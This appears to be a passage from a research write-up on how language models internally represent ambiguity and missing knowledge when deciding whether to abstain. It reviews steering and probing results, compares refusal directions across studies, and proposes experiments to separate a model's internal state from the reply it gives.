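| Ambiguity added | When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance? | In 1940 | Asks which bill the user means |
| Ambiguity subtracted | Who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth? | Pineworth is not a real country | Names a novelist |
| Missing knowledge subtracted | When was the last time the Eco Tough-Guys had a no-hitter? | This is not a recognised team | Gives a date in 2023 |
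| Missing knowledge subtracted | Who is the editor of the Canberra Times? | It lacks current information | Gives an invented name |

The reply about the Pledge asks for the missing detail, as expected of an ambiguity direction.

The Pineworth example is harder to interpret. After the ambiguity direction was subtracted, the model still described Pineworth as fictional in its written reasoning, but placed it in a real series of novels and credited the author with the anthem. The subtraction seems mainly to have changed what the model did with the information that the country isn't real, which it no longer treated as a reason to decline. Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction changed the model's assessment of the name itself, since the model then placed the fictional Eco Tough-Guys in a real league.

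The Canberra Times question counts as ambiguous because it gives no date. But the model originally declined to answer because it lacked current information, so this example may show an effect on how the model handles missing knowledge rather than ambiguity. We can't tell how common such cases are, because the judge recorded only whether the model abstained, not why.

### Separation by layer

Itai and colleagues also measured how clearly the two versions of the questions separate at each layer. They used the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between two class averages with the spread within each class. The ratio for missing knowledge rose in the middle layers, peaking at 1.15 at layer 23, while the ratio for ambiguity did not rise notably in those layers.

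They attribute this to the datasets. A fictional name is itself the reason to abstain, whereas an ambiguous question often just lacks a detail. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-4B stores information about only one film called Casino Royale, which would make the question unambiguous for the model.

A model can encode ambiguity even when the ratio is low. Suppose that removing the detail always shifts an activation by 1 in the same direction, but differences in topic spread the activations in each class by about 5. The classes then overlap almost completely. A probe applied to one question at a time would do badly, but averaging the differences within pairs would still recover the direction. This could explain why steering for ambiguity works even though the classes barely separate.

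### Three explanations for the overlap

At least three explanations could account for these results.

| Explanation | Where the directions should be similar | Should steering for one cause affect the other? |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared component:** the model represents a general reason not to answer, plus something specific to each cause. | From the middle layers onwards | Yes |
| **Late meeting:** the model represents the causes separately, and later layers combine them into a decision to decline. | Only near the reply | Yes |
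| **Dataset differences:** the pairs differ in other ways, such as length or unfamiliar names. | Wherever the model encodes those features | Only if those features affect abstention |

A cosine of 0.163 is compatible with an important shared component. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part *s* and a specific part, *a* or *u*. If all three parts are at right angles and *a* and *u* are equally long, then

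cosine = |s|² / (|s|² + |a|²)

Each direction then has a cosine of √0.163 ≈ 0.40 with the shared part. Itai and colleagues used pushes of length 16 for their main results, which would move the activation by about 6.5 along the shared part. They saw noticeable effects from pushes well below 16, so a shift of 6.5 could be enough to change the reply.

Steering can't distinguish a shared component from separate ambiguity and ignorance signals that meet in a later layer, because it would have the same effects in both cases. Suppose a later layer adds an ambiguity score to an ignorance score, and the model declines to answer if the total is above 1. A question about Pineworth scores 0 for ambiguity and 1.5 for ignorance, so the model declines. Subtracting 1 from the ambiguity score lowers the total to 0.5, and the model answers, although its ignorance score hasn't changed.

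Comparing layers is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge became more similar in deeper layers, as would be expected if the two signals meet late. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a different order when they compared missing knowledge with safety as reasons to decline. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic. Each set had one prompt to decline for missing knowledge, one to decline for safety, and a similar prompt to answer for each. They kept only sets where all six models declined and answered as intended.

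The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and halfway through the network. Differences between the reasons for declining emerged mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first computes the decision to decline and then the specific reason.

Itai and colleagues also studied questions that models decline for safety reasons, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.19 for this comparison. Prompt selection may explain part of the gap. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that the models declined or answered as intended, so their directions must include any signal that prepares the reply. Itai and colleagues did not select pairs by reply. The studies also used different models and chose layers differently. Son and colleagues did not test ambiguity.

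The probes give some evidence that a probe for missing knowledge detects more than a coming refusal. A probe trained on missing knowledge was 95% to 96% accurate on other prompts of that kind, but only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts. The models declined those prompts too, so a probe that mainly detected a coming refusal should have done better. The missing-knowledge probe may have relied on unfamiliar names. Probes trained on the safety prompts transferred better, with 81% to 86% accuracy on the missing-knowledge prompts.

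*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of reasons for declining, including incomplete requests and requests too indeterminate to answer. The directions for these reasons differed, but adding any of them had broadly similar effects on how often the models declined, including on requests they should have answered. The wording of the responses changed more. The direction for incomplete requests tended to produce short expressions of confusion, while the one for indeterminate requests led the model to call the task impossible.

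Joad and colleagues broke the activations into features and found a core shared by all the reasons for declining, plus other features specific to one or a few. This is consistent with a shared signal, but they read the activations at the token just before the reply, where separate signals that converge late would also produce a shared core. They suggest examining earlier tokens to separate features of the request from features of the reply.

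Dataset differences probably also explain some of the results. When Itai and colleagues computed directions from separately collected questions instead of matched pairs, steering had weaker effects, so unrelated differences between questions can make a direction less effective. Matching doesn't remove all of these differences. The clear version of the Casino Royale question is longer and contains most of its own answer. The ambiguous version therefore requires more knowledge, which could make the ambiguity direction resemble the one for missing knowledge. But differences like these don't easily explain why adding the ambiguity direction made the model ask which bill the user meant.

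The evidence on declining in general best fits a shared component combined with parts specific to each reason for declining. We don't yet know whether ambiguity and missing knowledge share this component before the model starts preparing its reply.

### How often models decline each kind of question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with questions a model should not answer directly. The next table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on the second kind, for three of the benchmark's six categories.

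| Category | What makes a direct answer inappropriate | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | There is no agreed answer, and more details would not help. | 79% |
| Underspecified context | The passage or problem omits a necessary detail. | 69% |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means. | 82% |

The differences may partly reflect the datasets. The categories also match the states only loosely. "Answer unknown" contains questions that nobody can answer, rather than questions about facts that one model lacks. "Underspecified context" includes a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and "underspecified intent" includes incomprehensible requests.

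Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive versions of Tülu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, and found that training generally increased abstention but reduced it for questions with underspecified context. If abstention depended only on one shared component, we would expect it to change in the same direction for every category of question. But training may also have changed how well the model detects missing details.

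The benchmark's judge counts "I don't know", a request for clarification and a list of answers for each reading all as abstentions. A reply that gives the populations of both Georgias therefore gets the same label as "I don't know". A probe trained on these labels would learn to group the two cases together. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also groups together hedging, admitting ignorance and asking for clarification.

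Language models may also struggle to identify the root cause of their uncertainty. *EARS* (2026) cites ConfuseBench, a benchmark on which they had this difficulty.

### Noticing a problem without declining

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often express uncertainty in their written reasoning and then give a definite answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, using problems with a missing premise and four AbstentionBench subsets. They used a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned that information was missing and whether the final answer was an abstention. They then trained the reasoning models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it.

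| Model | Noticed | Abstained | Noticed after training | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

Before training, the models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where their written reasoning identified the problem. After training, they abstained in nearly all of these cases, but they also began to decline 5% to 8% of the questions that did have an answer. Written reasoning doesn't measure activations directly, but a model must have had the information that a premise was missing in order to write it. A final answer therefore can't show that the model failed to represent the problem.

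Newer models also differ greatly in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised the models' abstention rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option was available. A probe that detects abstention would probably flag very different numbers of questions in these models, even if they all represented the questions the same way.

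### Varying the state and the reply separately

To find out what a probe meant to detect ambiguity actually detects, researchers could change the model's state while keeping the kind of reply the same, then change the kind of reply while keeping the state the same. They could ask for the populations of Norway, Georgia and Dharān under two instructions of equal length, one requiring a number every time and the other requiring the model to decline every time.

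| Comparison | If the probe detects ambiguity | If it detects the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia and Norway, both answered | Georgia scores higher | Same score |
| Georgia and Norway, both declined | Georgia scores higher | Same score |
| Georgia, declined and answered | Same score | Higher when declined |
| Georgia and Dharān, both answered | Georgia scores higher | Same score |

The last comparison also shows whether the probe separates ambiguity from missing knowledge, or only detects that something is wrong with the question.

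Instructions can change the activations, and declining when told to may work differently from declining without being told. Researchers should therefore also ask ambiguous questions without any instruction and compare those the model declines with those it answers. Sampling several replies to the same question would not help, because the activation at the end of the prompt is the same for every sample.

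The same data could help decide between the three explanations. Researchers would train one probe for ambiguity and another for missing knowledge, using only questions that the model answers, and test each probe on the other state at every layer. If the two states share a component, the probes should transfer to some extent from the middle layers onwards, even though the model never declines. If the states share only the decision to decline, the probes should transfer little. If dataset differences are responsible, the result should change when researchers build the pairs differently.

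The AmbiEnt dataset pairs ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses these pairs to find separate directions for lexical, syntactic, scope and pragmatic ambiguity. The sentences are not questions to a chat model, so these directions are less likely to reflect that the model is about to refuse. Researchers could test whether steering with them makes the model ask for clarification, and whether steering with a missing-knowledge direction makes it admit ignorance.
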